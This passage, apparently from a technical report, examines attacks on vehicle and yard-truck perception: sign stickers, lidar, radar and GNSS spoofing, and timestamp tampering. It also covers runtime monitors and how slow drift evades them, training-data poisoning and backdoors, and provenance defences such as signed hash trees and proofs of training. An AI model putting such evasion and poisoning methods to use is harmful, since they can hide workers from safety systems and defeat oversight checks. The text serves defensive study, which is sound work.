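The best-known evasion attacks use stickers or posters to make a sign recogniser miss a real sign or report a false one. Some need only light, as in an experiment described by Gupta and Passerone, where a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign and the classifier read it as 80. Another experiment used reflective patches that take effect only when headlights shine on them at night, so an inspector would probably find nothing wrong by day.

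Most such experiments attack research models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from best-selling US brands. They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs with patterns developed on publicly available models. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack method, source model and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. However, an attack worked every time against certain functions of certain cars.

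One likely reason for the low rate is that the cars remember signs. Once a car detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until it has passed it. To hide a sign, the attacker has to fool the camera at every moment when it could detect the sign, whereas a fake sign has to work only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the camera has n independent chances, then

- hiding a real sign succeeds with probability pⁿ
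- showing a fake sign succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 50% and five chances, the system misses a hidden sign about 3% of the time and accepts a fake one about 97% of the time. In practice the chances aren't independent, because the light and the sticker stay the same from frame to frame, so the difference will usually be smaller. It is still large enough to change the assessment of earlier work. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew everything about the model.

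### False lidar and radar returns

An attacker can also fire laser pulses at a lidar, timed to look like reflections. Most research has studied how this adds false obstacles or hides real ones, but it can also make a vehicle lose track of its position, because many vehicles locate themselves by matching successive lidar scans. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) compared two attacks on positioning. The older one adds a fixed false wall 50 metres away, and the newer one varies the distance of the false points between 1 and 50 metres in a five-second cycle. Averaged over three positioning algorithms, the success rate was 22.8% for the fixed wall and 87.2% for the moving points. A yard truck under such an attack might still detect people but drive into an area it isn't supposed to enter.

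Radar is vulnerable in similar ways. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks that add false objects, shift real ones or drown out their echoes, and note that automatic emergency braking relies on radar. The attacker has to predict the radar's signal and be close enough to overpower real echoes. Newer lidars and some radars vary their signals at random to make prediction harder, though researchers have found attacks on the newer lidars.

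### Position

Satellite navigation provides the clearest evidence of interference outside laboratories. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals with noise, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing makes the receiver report a wrong position that may look normal.

Airlines sent their trade body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), 36,253 reports of interference between January 2023 and September 2024. According to a summary by IATA (2025), 10,497 of them concerned spoofing. In 2025, reports of spoofing were 193% higher than in 2023, and reports of jamming were 67% higher, according to Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation* (2026).

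Reports greatly understate how often aircraft lose the GPS signal. Reported cases come to 0.77 per 1,000 flights. Data recorded on board give an estimated 59 losses per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 31 in 2022, according to Business Today's *IATA sounds alert on GPS jamming spike* (2025). The reports and the onboard data cover different periods, and not every loss is due to interference, but these differences are unlikely to explain a factor of more than 70.

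A wrong position can affect several functions at once. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (Franklin, 2026), a post on the European aviation safety agency's website, lists flight management, terrain awareness and surveillance among the functions that rely on satellite navigation. Airlines reported 8,896 events involving ground-proximity warning systems, which compare the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain. These systems are mostly conventional software, so the figure shows how common the bad input is but doesn't show how a learned component would respond to it.

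### Time

Sensor fusion works only if the camera frame and the lidar scan are from the same moment. Cameras and lidars record at different rates, so the fusion software pairs the frame and scan with the closest timestamps, provided the difference is within a set tolerance. It doesn't check whether their contents match.

*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that make a vehicle's software combine sensor data from different moments. In one example, a lidar scan recorded at 163 milliseconds contains only genuine measurements but carries a forged timestamp of 183 milliseconds, so the software pairs it with a later camera frame. An attacker could do this by taking over a sensor unit through a software flaw, or by interfering with the protocol that synchronises the vehicle's clocks, which has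 no built-in way to check who sent a time message.

In tests on recorded drives, delaying the lidar by one frame cut the average precision of car detection by up to 88.5%. Delaying the camera by three frames cut a measure of tracking accuracy by 73%. For a lidar that scans ten times a second, one frame is 0.1 seconds, in which a car doing 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. Some of the drop in precision comes from boxes drawn where a car had been a moment earlier, not from missed cars. But when Shahriar and colleagues ran the delay attack in a full driving simulation, it caused collisions as well as braking for objects that weren't there.

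Logs depend on the same timestamps. If the truck's lidar clock is 0.3 seconds ahead, the log could show the truck braking before the lidar detected the worker, and investigators might look for the fault in the wrong place. Satellite receivers often supply the time as well as the position, so one false signal can corrupt both.

### Range checks and signed messages

The simplest defence is to reject impossible values. The truck can discard a lidar distance below zero, or a position that jumps 50 metres in a second. Such checks catch broken cables and crude attacks, but an attacker can stay within the limits. Suppose the truck uses its speed and heading to predict each position from the last accepted one, and rejects any reading more than one metre from the prediction. An attacker who shifts the position by a further 20 centimetres every second passes every check and has moved it 12 metres after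 a minute. Zhang and colleagues describe satellite spoofing that works this way, with small errors that grow slowly enough to pass the vehicle's filters. The checks also miss the error of a slowly ageing sensor, because it grows just as gradually.

More elaborate checks look for objects that move in impossible ways or don't belong in the scene. A delayed lidar scan can pass these too, because it shows a real scene in which everything moved normally.

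To authenticate messages, the sensor unit uses a secret key to compute a short code from each one, and the receiver checks the code with its own key. The receiver can then detect messages forged or changed by someone on the truck's network who doesn't have the secret key. If each message also has a running number, the receiver can reject replays. But a valid code proves only that the message came from a device with the key. A lidar will still sign distances falsified by a laser, and a sensor unit controlled by an attacker will sign a false timestamp.

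### A cross-check for the yard truck

Suppose the truck stops if either the camera or the lidar detects a person. In ordinary use, the camera component misses 1 worker in 100, and a separate lidar component misses 1 in 50. If their failures are independent, both miss the same worker with probability

0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000.

If something such as thick steam blinds both sensors in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, the probability of a miss becomes 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0002, or about 1 in 830. This shared cause then accounts for most of the misses.

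| Situation | Worker missed, camera only | Worker missed, camera and lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1% | 0.02% |
| The same, plus a shared cause in 1 of 1,000 encounters | 1.1% | 0.12% |
| Attack that always hides the worker from the camera | 100% | 2% |
| Attack that always hides the worker from both | 100% | 100% |

The second sensor cuts misses from 100% to 2% when an attack targets only the camera. It does not help against an attack that works on both sensors, and the figure of 1 in 5,000 no longer applies in that case.

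Because the truck stops when either sensor detects a person, an attacker can halt it by making one sensor detect someone who is not there. Requiring both sensors to agree would make this harder, but the truck would then miss about 3% of workers in ordinary use, and an attacker could cause an accident by hiding a worker from just one sensor. Stopping on either signal is the better choice for a truck that can safely stand still.

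It is less clear how hard it is to fool both sensors. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, inserted matching false cars and pedestrians into the camera images and lidar scans of 400 recorded street scenes. A detector that combines the two kinds of data accepted the false objects in 342 scenes (85.5%). But Khan and Hasan copied these objects from real recordings, so the result mostly shows that the detector finds realistic objects, as it is designed to do. They didn't build the equipment for a real attack, which would have to project an infrared pattern and inject lidar signals at matching positions, within tens of milliseconds of each other, at a moving vehicle.

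There may be easier ways to fool two sensors. Zhang and colleagues cite a physical object designed to avoid detection by both camera and lidar, which requires no timing. They also describe how a false satellite position can distort lidar scans, because some vehicles use their position data to correct the scans for their own movement. Satellite navigation and lidar would then fail together, although they appear independent. However, the published attack requires the victim's own lidar data, which the reviewers doubt an attacker could get.

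Of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning in the review, researchers tested only four against sensor fusion, which combines data from more than one sensor. The success rates reported for the other 55 may therefore be too high for vehicles that use sensor fusion.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

A runtime monitor is a separate mechanism that checks inputs or outputs during operation and can reject them or trigger a safe action. Some monitors estimate whether an input resembles the training data, because a classifier's own confidence is a poor guide to this. Several studies reviewed by Gopinath and colleagues found that neural networks can still assign high confidence to their outputs on data unlike anything they were trained on.

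A monitor that flags unfamiliar input can miss a forgery and also raise false alarms. It passes a replayed recording of the empty yard because the recording looks familiar. A worker in a carnival costume looks unfamiliar and is flagged, even though the component may still detect the person. One of the reviewed studies therefore monitors the safety condition itself, which for the truck might be its distance from the nearest obstacle, rather than treating all unfamiliar input as dangerous.

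False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. The truck processes ten frames a second, so a monitor that wrongly flags one frame in 1,000 would raise 36 false alarms an hour. If the truck stopped for each one, somebody would soon make the monitor less sensitive or turn it off. Requiring several flagged frames in a row reduces false alarms but delays the response. The checks also take computing time, ranging from less than a millisecond each to a large increase in the time the component needs for each result.

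### A safe fallback

When a data check fails, the system needs a safe fallback. The yard truck can stop, but an aircraft's crew needs another way to navigate. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) reports that interference with satellite navigation disrupted a Finnair flight's approach to Kuopio, Finland, in November 2026. The crew climbed away and landed safely from another direction.

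Aviation's record suggests that this kind of fallback works well against lost signals. IATA (2026) counted 51 accidents of all kinds in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.3 per million flights, while the estimated rate of signal loss was 59,000 per million. Spoofing is harder to handle because the receiver keeps reporting a position, so the crew may have no reason to switch to another source.

An attacker can also exploit the fallback, because anyone who can trigger the monitor can stop the truck. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks that place ordinary objects where they will make a vehicle's planner brake or take a detour. In a freight yard, this mostly causes delays. But a truck that stops on a railway crossing is in danger, so the developers have to decide in advance where it may stop and how it gets there. If it has to drive to a safe spot, it needs at least one sensor that the attack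 or fault hasn't affected.

People may also have to take over. Only one of the 27 studies in the review by Gopinath and colleagues describes a system that warns its operator about unfamiliar input, and none tested how operators respond to such a warning.

### Monitors with a corrupted baseline

As with the yellow vests, a monitor can't flag an error that is already in its baseline, and a faulty sensor can put one there.

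Suppose the true pressure in a hydraulic system is 3,000 pounds per square inch (psi), and a monitor raises an alarm when a reading differs by more than 5% from the average it learned. With a correct sensor, it accepts readings from 2,850 to 3,150 psi. If engineers calibrate the monitor while the sensor reads 15% too high, it learns an average of 3,450 psi, accepts readings from about 3,280 to 3,620 psi, and raises no alarm about the faulty sensor. When a mechanic replaces the sensor with a working one, the monitor flags the correct reading of 3,000 psi as a fault.

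Updating the average continually doesn't solve this. If the sensor drifts by half a percent a week, each reading stays well within 5% of the last few weeks' average, and the accepted range moves along with the error. The engineers need a reference that doesn't come from the same sensor, such as a reading from a calibrated gauge.

### When bad input becomes training data

Retraining on experience data can spread one sensor's fault to other machines. Kabashkin (2025), in *Federated Unlearning Framework for Digital Twin–Based Aviation Health Monitoring*, simulated aircraft that used federated learning to train a shared model for detecting faults, including hydraulic faults. From round 21 of training, the pressure sensors on one aircraft drifted upwards with no attacker involved, and by round 50 they read 15% too high.

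By round 40, the shared model's recall for hydraulic faults (the share of real faults it detected) had fallen from 91.1% to 78.3%. The share it missed had therefore more than doubled, from 8.9% to 21.7%. (Kabashkin gives the increase in missed faults as 34%, which doesn't fit these figures.) The model had learned to accept raised pressure as normal, yet the extra misses were mainly faults with low pressure. This may be because a real pressure loss on the drifting aircraft looked like a normal reading, which made the model worse at telling the two apart across the whole fleet.

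The system flagged the aircraft at round 50, when its updates to the shared model had diverged from those of the other aircraft and a maintenance report confirmed that its sensors were out of calibration. Removing its contributions restored most of the lost recall. The data were synthetic or only partly realistic, and a real fleet might behave differently. The size of the effect depends on how much weight one aircraft has in training and would presumably be smaller in a large fleet with many similar hydraulic systems.

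The yard faces the same problem if its developers let the current component label new images. Suppose it misses 10% of crouching workers through a clean lens and 60% through a dirty one. The trucks record 1,000 new images of crouching workers, 200 of them through dirty lenses. The component labels 120 of those 200 images and 80 of the other 800 as "no person". When the developers add the new images to the original 2,000, the combined set has 200 wrong labels out of 3,000 (6.7%). The next version will probably miss more crouching workers, and it may then label the images for the version after that.

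If developers use a monitor to choose new training images and discard everything it flags, they lose the rare scenes they most need. But if they collect the flagged images as the most informative ones, anyone who can trigger the monitor can get images into the training set, which makes data poisoning easier. The developers can hold back new recordings until a person has checked the labels of the flagged ones and a maintenance record shows that the sensor was working properly when it made the recordings. In Kabashkin's simulation, this rule would have kept the drifting aircraft's data out of the shared model if mechanics had checked the aircraft's sensors soon after round 21.

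## What does a provenance check prove?

The yard's developers can hold back recordings from a faulty sensor only if they know which sensor made each recording. This information is part of the data's provenance, the record of their origin and handling. A provenance check compares the data with this record and must also test whether the record is still the original.

### What goes into the record

For one image of a crouching worker in the freight yard, the record might contain these entries:

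| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Source and device | Truck 3, camera 7, with its serial number |
| Time | 14 March 2026, 07:42:10, by the truck's clock |
| Conditions | Wet ground, low sun, lens cleaned the day before |
| Labeller | Annotator 12, using version 3 of the instructions |
| Changes | Cropped to 640 by 640 pixels, with the name and version of the software |
| Version | Data set 2.1, training part |
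| Use | Version 5.0 of the truck's component |

Some of these entries are useful without any cryptography. The developers can use the camera and time to identify frames from the same incident, and so avoid leakage between the training and test data. They can use the conditions to count their images of crouching workers on wet ground in low sun. CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (2026), a manual for a format described below, also lists the criteria for selecting the data. These matter if, for instance, the developers mostly collected frames that an earlier version of the component got wrong.

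A provenance record is itself a file, so anyone who can edit both the images and the record can change the images and then update the record to match. The check therefore has to rely on something an attacker can't rewrite.

### From 100,000 images to one hash

Dahme, whose attack on a vehicle-sound classifier needed only 48 changed labels, also proposes a defence. Applied to the yard's images, it has five steps:

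1. Compute a hash of each image file, a fingerprint that is 256 bits long here. Then hash the image's identifier, its label and the file's hash together. The result is called a leaf.
2. Hash the leaves in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and continue until one hash is left. This structure is a hash tree, or Merkle tree, and the last hash is the top hash.
3. Sign the top hash with a secret key, so that others can check it with the public key.
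4. Publish the signed top hash in a log that people can add to but not edit.
5. Before training, recompute the tree from the files and stop if the top hash differs from the published one.

The leaf has to include the label because an attacker can change labels without changing the image files. The entries also need separators or fixed lengths. Without them, image 1 with label 12 and image 11 with label 2 both become "112" when joined, and can share a leaf.

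For 100,000 images, the tree needs 17 levels above the leaves, since 16 levels hold only 65,536 images and 17 hold 131,072. If someone changes one crouching worker's label to "no person", the leaf changes, and so does the hash above it at each of the 17 levels. One wrong label in 100,000 is too few to affect an accuracy score, but the check fails just as it would for 50,000 wrong labels. To pass the check, an attacker would need different data with the same top hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find it.

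The tree also allows a short proof that one image belongs to the set. After an accident, an investigator might want to confirm that a particular image was in the training data, while the company wants to keep the other 99,999 private. The company hands over the image, its label and the 17 neighbouring hashes (544 bytes in total) on the path to the top. The investigator combines them and compares the result with the published top hash. A basic hash tree has no equally short proof that an image was not in the set.

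The log is needed because a signature doesn't reliably show when it was made. Someone with the key could alter the data, sign the new top hash and backdate the signature. Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, note that a signature's date depends either on a local clock, which an attacker may have set, or on a trusted time service. A log preserves the order of its entries. It also lets the developers get the top hash from somewhere other than the folder that holds the images, where an attacker with write access could replace both the images and the hash.

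Equipment in trucks and chemical plants can stay in service for decades, and Dahme warns that today's usual signatures may not stay secure that long. A large enough quantum computer could break them, and its owner could then forge a signed record for poisoned data. Dahme therefore recommends a signature method, standardised in 2024, that should resist such computers, while the hashes can stay as they are.

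### Signing from stage to stage

Legitimate processing changes hashes too. After the developers crop an image, its new hash has no visible relation to the old one. To connect the two, whoever does the cropping signs a statement that lists the input hash, the output hash, and the program and settings used.

In the yard, this could work as follows. The truck's recorder signs the raw frames. The labelling team checks that signature, adds labels and signs the labelled set. The data engineers check the labelling team's signature, crop the images, split them into training and test data, and sign again. The training program checks the engineers' signature before training starts. After training, the training team signs the finished model together with the top hash of its training data. If an intruder alters labels after the labelling team has signed them, the engineers' check fails, and they know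 the change happened between those two stages.

Developers have to include more than images and labels in a provenance check. Dahme lists other files that an attacker could change, including those that assign each recording to the training or test set. Stokes and colleagues also hash the training software, since someone who can replace it can remove the check. Their records link to the records of whatever went into a product. For a component built on a public vision model, these links would lead to that model and, if its makers kept records, to its training data.

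A provenance check can still miss a change made within a stage. If a data engineer receives the correctly signed labels, changes 250 of them and signs the result, the next stage's check passes. Someone could discover the change by rerunning the stage's intended processing on the same input and comparing hashes, provided the software gives exactly the same output each time.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) narrows this gap by running each stage in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps other programs out and produces a signed statement of which program ran there. Each stage's record includes the hash of the previous stage's record, so a buyer can follow the chain from the model back to the first data set. An engineer could then no longer alter labels by hand without leaving a trace. But a program with a mistake or a malicious rule that somebody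 approved would still run in the protected area.

Spoczynski and colleagues also assume that the hardware has no known weaknesses and that the operators of Atlas's log and verification service can be trusted. They exclude physical attacks on the processor, and they report that support for graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training, was still incomplete.

### What the checks cost

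In preliminary tests, Spoczynski and colleagues found that Atlas lengthened training by less than 8%. They tested it by fine-tuning existing language models, so the figure may differ for a camera component trained from scratch.

Stokes and colleagues describe a design but give no timings for checking training data. They point out that training programs read data in small batches, and that checking each batch as it arrives requires a separate set of hashes for every batch size. This is a practical difficulty because developers often try several sizes to see which works best.

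*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) avoids this by adding the images' hashes together instead of pairing them in a tree. The sum is the same in any order, so the training program can shuffle the images, and developers can add or remove one without starting again. The graphics processor computes the sum while it loads the data. In a test on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, in batches of 32, authentication took 13% of the time spent loading and preparing data, compared with 41% for an ordinary processor using standard signing software.

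The sum is complete only once every image has gone through, so by the time a mismatch appears, training has already used the altered images and the developers have to discard the model. Dahme's check avoids this by coming before training, but an attacker can still alter the files between the check and training. Developers who want to rule out both problems can do both checks.

Computing time and storage are weak reasons to skip provenance checks on a data set like the yard's. If each image takes up 500 kilobytes, the whole set comes to 50 gigabytes. Gan and Ghodsi needed up to 26 seconds to hash a language model of about 8.6 gigabytes on an ordinary processor. At that rate, hashing the yard's images would take two and a half minutes. Storage matters even less. Keeping a hash and source for every image added 6.5% to the size of CIFAR-10, because its images are tiny. The same 200 bytes per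 image would add 0.04% to a 500-kilobyte photograph.

Checking a petabyte of data would take one processor about 35 days, though many processors can share the work. For very large collections, *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) suggests signing only a sample of the data. This makes the check much weaker. If the signature covers a random 1% of the records and an attacker alters 250 records without knowing which ones it covers, the check has a 92% chance of catching at least one. If the attacker alters only 21, the chance falls to 19%. An attacker who can find out which records are in the sample can avoid detection by altering only the others.

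### Inventories of data and models

A company that buys a component rarely sees the supplier's training data, let alone the signed records of each stage, but it may get an inventory. Software suppliers already list the parts of their products in machine-readable files called software bills of materials. The two best-known formats for these files now have entries for models and data sets.

One is CycloneDX, from the OWASP Foundation, a software security non-profit. Its latest version, 1.7, came out in October 2025, and its developers are preparing version 2.0. The other is SPDX, a Linux Foundation project whose stable version is 3.0.1. In January 2026, SPDX (2026) published a first candidate for version 3.1 and asked people to use it only for testing. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes a new section on safety and revised sections on AI and data sets. In September 2026, the candidate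 was still the latest version news on SPDX's news page. ISO (2026) has put version 3.0 to a vote as an international standard.

Both formats came out of software management, and their required entries reflect that. To conform to SPDX's *Dataset* profile, for example, an inventory has to state the licence that the supplier declares for each data set and the licence that the inventory's author concludes applies. This protects the buyer from a lawsuit but gives little evidence of whether a truck will stop. It is unsettled which further entries an AI system needs. In its guidance on minimum contents, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) says only that there may be some.

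Safronov and colleagues argue that an SPDX or CycloneDX inventory can list a data set and its hash but can't prove that a particular model came from it. Their format, TAIBOM, has linked, signed entries for each data set, training program, set of trained weights and deployed system. The comparison slightly understates what CycloneDX can do. It has been able to describe how a component was trained since version 1.5 in 2023, and to attach formal attestations since version 1.6.

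The supplier fills in the entries in all three formats, and nothing stops it from leaving out an embarrassing data set. TAIBOM's link from data to model is a statement signed by the party that did the training, so the buyer can hold that party to account if the statement turns out to be false. The inventory is still worth asking for, because when researchers find poisoned data in a public collection, the buyer can check whether the supplier declared using it.

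### Proving how a model was trained

A proof of training is meant to replace trust in the supplier's word with a mathematical check. In the definition given by *ZKBoost*, a 2026 paper about one widely used learning method, the supplier first publishes a commitment to the data and another to the model, each of which fixes the content without revealing it. The supplier then produces a proof that running the stated training procedure on those data gives that model. The definition requires that nobody can produce a valid proof without knowing a data set that matches the commitment and gives the model, and that the proof reveals nothing more about the data or the model.

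Such proofs could help a buyer who is not allowed to see the data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that also lets auditors ask questions about the committed data later and get proven answers. The yard company could ask how many images are labelled "crouching" without seeing any of them.

The proof takes a lot of computation because it has to cover every adjustment that training makes to the network. Kaizen, the system presented in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), took 22 minutes per training step in its first version and later about 15. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists the later figure along with several others. The table also includes *zkDL* (2023) and the system described in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025), which are not in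 that comparison.

| System | What it trained | Time to prove one training step |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Image network, 10 million parameters | 882 seconds |
| ZkAudit | Image network, 3.5 million parameters | 328 seconds |
| *zkDL* | 8-layer network, 10 million parameters | Under 1 second |
| Akgül and colleagues | A small addition to a language model | 17 to 31 seconds |

Kaizen handled 16 images per step, so one pass through the yard's 100,000 images would take 6,250 steps. The proof for that pass would take 64 days, and training usually needs many passes. With zkDL, which handled 64 examples per step, the proof for one pass would take less than half an hour. However, the two systems worked on different networks, so the smaller figure is not a sound basis for planning a truck's component. Checking a finished Kaizen proof takes a fraction of a second, however long the training was.

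An independent auditor could also repeat the training and compare the results, as Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) propose in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. They report that each step takes about a 220th of the resources Kaizen needs. Different graphics processors round numbers slightly differently, and the differences grow over thousands of steps, so much of their work is on making the two runs agree exactly. The auditor also has to see the data. For a component as small as the truck's, a second training run under a confidentiality agreement is probably the most practical of these options.

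Other proofs need less computation, but they prove different things. Liang and colleagues estimate that theirs takes 41 to 59 seconds for language models with more than a billion parameters, regardless of how long training took. The supplier proves the model's score on examples that the auditor picks after the supplier has committed to the model. This prevents the supplier from tuning the model to the test, but the proof doesn't cover the training data, and a backdoored model can pass if none of the examples contains the trigger. *ZKPROV* (2025) needs less than a second to prove that an answer comes from a medical model trained on an authorised data set, but it doesn't prove that the data deserved the authorisation.

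The same is true of a full proof of training. A supplier can commit to a poisoned data set, train on it honestly and prove every step. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis from Delft, points out that these proofs do not restrict where the committed data came from. Sharma adds a test of whether each training record belongs to a set that its owner committed to beforehand. The test takes 4.5 milliseconds and 20 kilobytes per record, which would come to seven and a half minutes and 2 gigabytes for the yard's images.

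So far Sharma has tried the method only on simple models, using credit-card records with up to 23 features. The proof of training and the membership test use separate commitments, and nothing yet forces the trainer to put the same data into both.

### Checks that pass on bad data

When a check passes, the developers know whose key was used to sign the data and that the data have not changed since. This assumes that the key is still secret and that nobody has tampered with the checking program. The next table applies the check to several ways the yard's data could go wrong.

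| What happened | Check before training |
|---|---|
| A failing disk flipped a label after signing | Fails |
| An intruder changed labels after signing | Fails |
| An annotator took a crouching worker for a pile of sacks | Passes |
| An annotator mislabelled workers on purpose | Passes |
| Someone shone a laser into the lidar during recording | Passes |
| Nobody photographed crouching workers on wet ground | Passes |
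| Someone with the signing key signed altered data | Passes, but leaves an extra entry in the log |

The first two cases look alike because a changed hash doesn't show who or what changed the file. If the developers have kept the original leaves, they can see which images differ and restore them from a backup.

The third and fourth cases also look alike, and the signature may do some harm if people read too much into it. Dahme concludes that "the only reliable defenses" against the two attacks on the sound classifier are those that remove trust in unsigned files. This is reasonable if the attacker is an intruder who edits files between stages. But Dahme's list of possible attackers also includes a compromised labelling contractor, who would sign the false labels as finished work. Safronov and colleagues list detecting data poisoning as a use of TAIBOM, but warn that "trusted" in their sense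 doesn't mean secure, and that everything depends on honest data providers and signers.

### The time before the signature

If the labels sit in an ordinary database for two weeks before the labelling team signs them, anyone with access to the database can change them during that time, and the signature will then protect the changed version.

The remedy is to sign earlier: each camera can sign its frames as it records them, and each annotator can sign each label when submitting it. With 20 cameras and 20 annotators, the yard then has 40 keys to protect instead of one or two. Thieves have more chances to steal a key, but each key is less useful to them, since an annotator's key covers only that person's 5,000 images.

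However early data is signed, the signature cannot prevent a false reading. For example, a lidar signs its distance measurements even when a laser has falsified them. The maintenance log and a second sensor are better evidence of whether a reading is correct.

### Stolen keys and insiders

Data signed with a stolen key pass every check. The log helps only if somebody reads it. The key's rightful owner can then spot an entry that nobody on the team made. Once the owner knows roughly when the theft happened, the order of the entries shows which signatures predate it and can still be trusted. Without a log, the thief could backdate new signatures and cast doubt on all the old ones.

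Withdrawing a signature is hard because later stages rely on it. If the labelling team's key was stolen, the cropped images, the trained component and any later version fine-tuned from it all depend on labels that may be false. Safronov and colleagues leave to future work how to withdraw such signatures and rebuild the chain afterwards.

Insiders can tamper with models or data without stealing anything. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who sabotaged the company's own models, a case that became public in 2024. They take it as a reason to check models and data before every use. Such checks catch an insider who alters files that someone else has signed, but not one who signs the files, and Sentry assumes that signers are honest. The yard company can require two people to sign each version of the data set, so that a dishonest employee needs an accomplice or has to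 deceive a colleague. Even with a single signer, the record links each batch of labels to a name, which helps when someone looks for the bad ones.

### Old data sets

Many data sets are older than any of these methods. Akgül and colleagues cite an audit of widely used text collections that found licences and sources missing or ambiguous. Developers can hash and sign an older data set today, but the signature covers only what happens to it afterwards. For example, the annotations of the original KITTI street images omit some pedestrians, and signing the data set now would not correct that.

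Some public image collections are lists of web addresses that each user downloads the pictures from. Gan and Ghodsi describe an attack, found by other researchers, in which someone buys an expired web domain and puts different pictures at the listed addresses. Users can detect the swap if the makers of the list recorded a hash of each picture when they compiled it. But if a developer downloads the pictures after the swap and only then computes the hashes, they will match the attacker's pictures and later checks will pass.

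When data has no recorded history, developers have to examine its content, and the experiments on poisoned images showed the weaknesses of such screening. Developers can also limit the damage by not using this data for the cases where a mistake is most dangerous. The yard might use an old public collection to teach its component what trailers look like, and its own recorded and signed images to teach it to recognize crouching workers.

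### Synthetic data

If the yard's developers fill a gap in their coverage with 500 generated images of crouching workers on wet ground in low sun, there is no camera or real worker to document, so the record has to describe the program that made the images. It should include the generator's version and hash, the settings and prompts, the random seed for each image, and the rule for choosing which images to keep. It should also lead back to the generator's training data. The links in the records of Stokes and colleagues could do this.

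If the provenance record goes back only as far as the generator, a valid signature shows only which program produced the images. A generator trained on too few pictures of people bending down may show them all in the same pose, and all 500 signatures will still be valid. Inspecting the images may not reveal a problem either. In the experiments on subliminal learning, knowing which model wrote the lists of numbers was more informative than reading the lists.

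Someone else with the seed and the exact software can regenerate an image and compare its hash with the recorded one. Rounding differences between graphics processors complicate this comparison, as they do when repeating a training run.

Labels can be synthetic as well. When the current component labels new images for its successor, the labeller entry has to name the component and its version. Otherwise, objects the component missed because of a dirty lens look like a human annotator's omissions, and the developers have no reason to check those labels first.

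## How do provenance records help to find bad data and repair the component?

A provenance record shows which images have the same origin, although it can't show whether a label is right. Knowing the origin helps because bad data tend to come in batches. A dirty lens spoils every frame from one camera, and a careless or dishonest annotator affects only the labels they enter. Developers can therefore test a whole source at once, before training or after something has gone wrong in service.

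### Testing one source at a time

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, believed they were the first to use provenance records to filter out poisoned data. Until then, people had mainly consulted such records after an attack. The method works like this:

1. Choose one entry in the record, such as the camera, and group the training data by it.
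2. Train one model on all the data and another on everything except one group.
3. Score both models on a trusted test set, whose labels somebody has checked.
4. If the model trained without the group scores higher, reject the group. Then go on to the next.

Older methods tested examples one at a time in the same way. But one poisoned image barely changes a score, whereas a few hundred together may change it noticeably. Grouping also saves computation. The freight yard has 20 cameras, so its developers would need about 20 retrainings instead of 100,000.

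A second version of the method needs no trusted test set. The developers randomly split each source's data into a training part and an evaluation part. When they test a source, they remove its data from both parts.

Baracaldo's team show why with a small example. Each input is a single number x, and the correct label is usually 1 above zero and 0 below it. They add 30 poisoned points to 200 clean ones. The poisoned points are all labelled 0, with ten at x = 10 and twenty at x = 1. A model trained on half of the combined points puts the boundary between the labels at 2.84. Without the poisoned points, the boundary moves to −0.20, close to the correct value of zero.

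| Points used for evaluation | Accuracy, trained with the suspect source | Accuracy, trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect source included | 82% | 78% |
| Suspect source left out | 82% | 93% |

The poisoned points at x = 1 cause the fall to 78%. With the boundary at 2.84, the model labels them 0, which matches their false label and counts as correct. With the boundary at −0.20, it labels them 1, which counts as an error. The better model therefore looks worse until the suspect source is also removed from the evaluation data.

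In one of the main experiments, two of 12 simulated devices sent only poisoned data, which lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. With 280 trusted test points, the method brought accuracy close to that of a model trained only on clean data, but it did not help with fewer than 120. The experiments used small problems and simple classifiers, and each device sent either only clean data or only poisoned data, which makes the bad devices easier to identify.

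The method can also lower accuracy. In a run with 50 data points per device and a tenth of the devices compromised, accuracy was 85.8% with no defence and 83.4% with the method, presumably because it had rejected honest devices. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues added a threshold in a follow-up paper, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*. They measured how much the score changed in 20 trials with groups known to be clean, and rejected a source only if removing it improved the score by more than the average change in those trials plus one standard deviation. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 16% of honest sources would still exceed this threshold, or about three of the yard's 20 cameras. A higher threshold would reject fewer honest cameras but miss more bad ones.

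The follow-up also tested the version without trusted data. That version improved accuracy when fewer than 25% of the devices were compromised, but not when 25% were.

### Where testing by source fails

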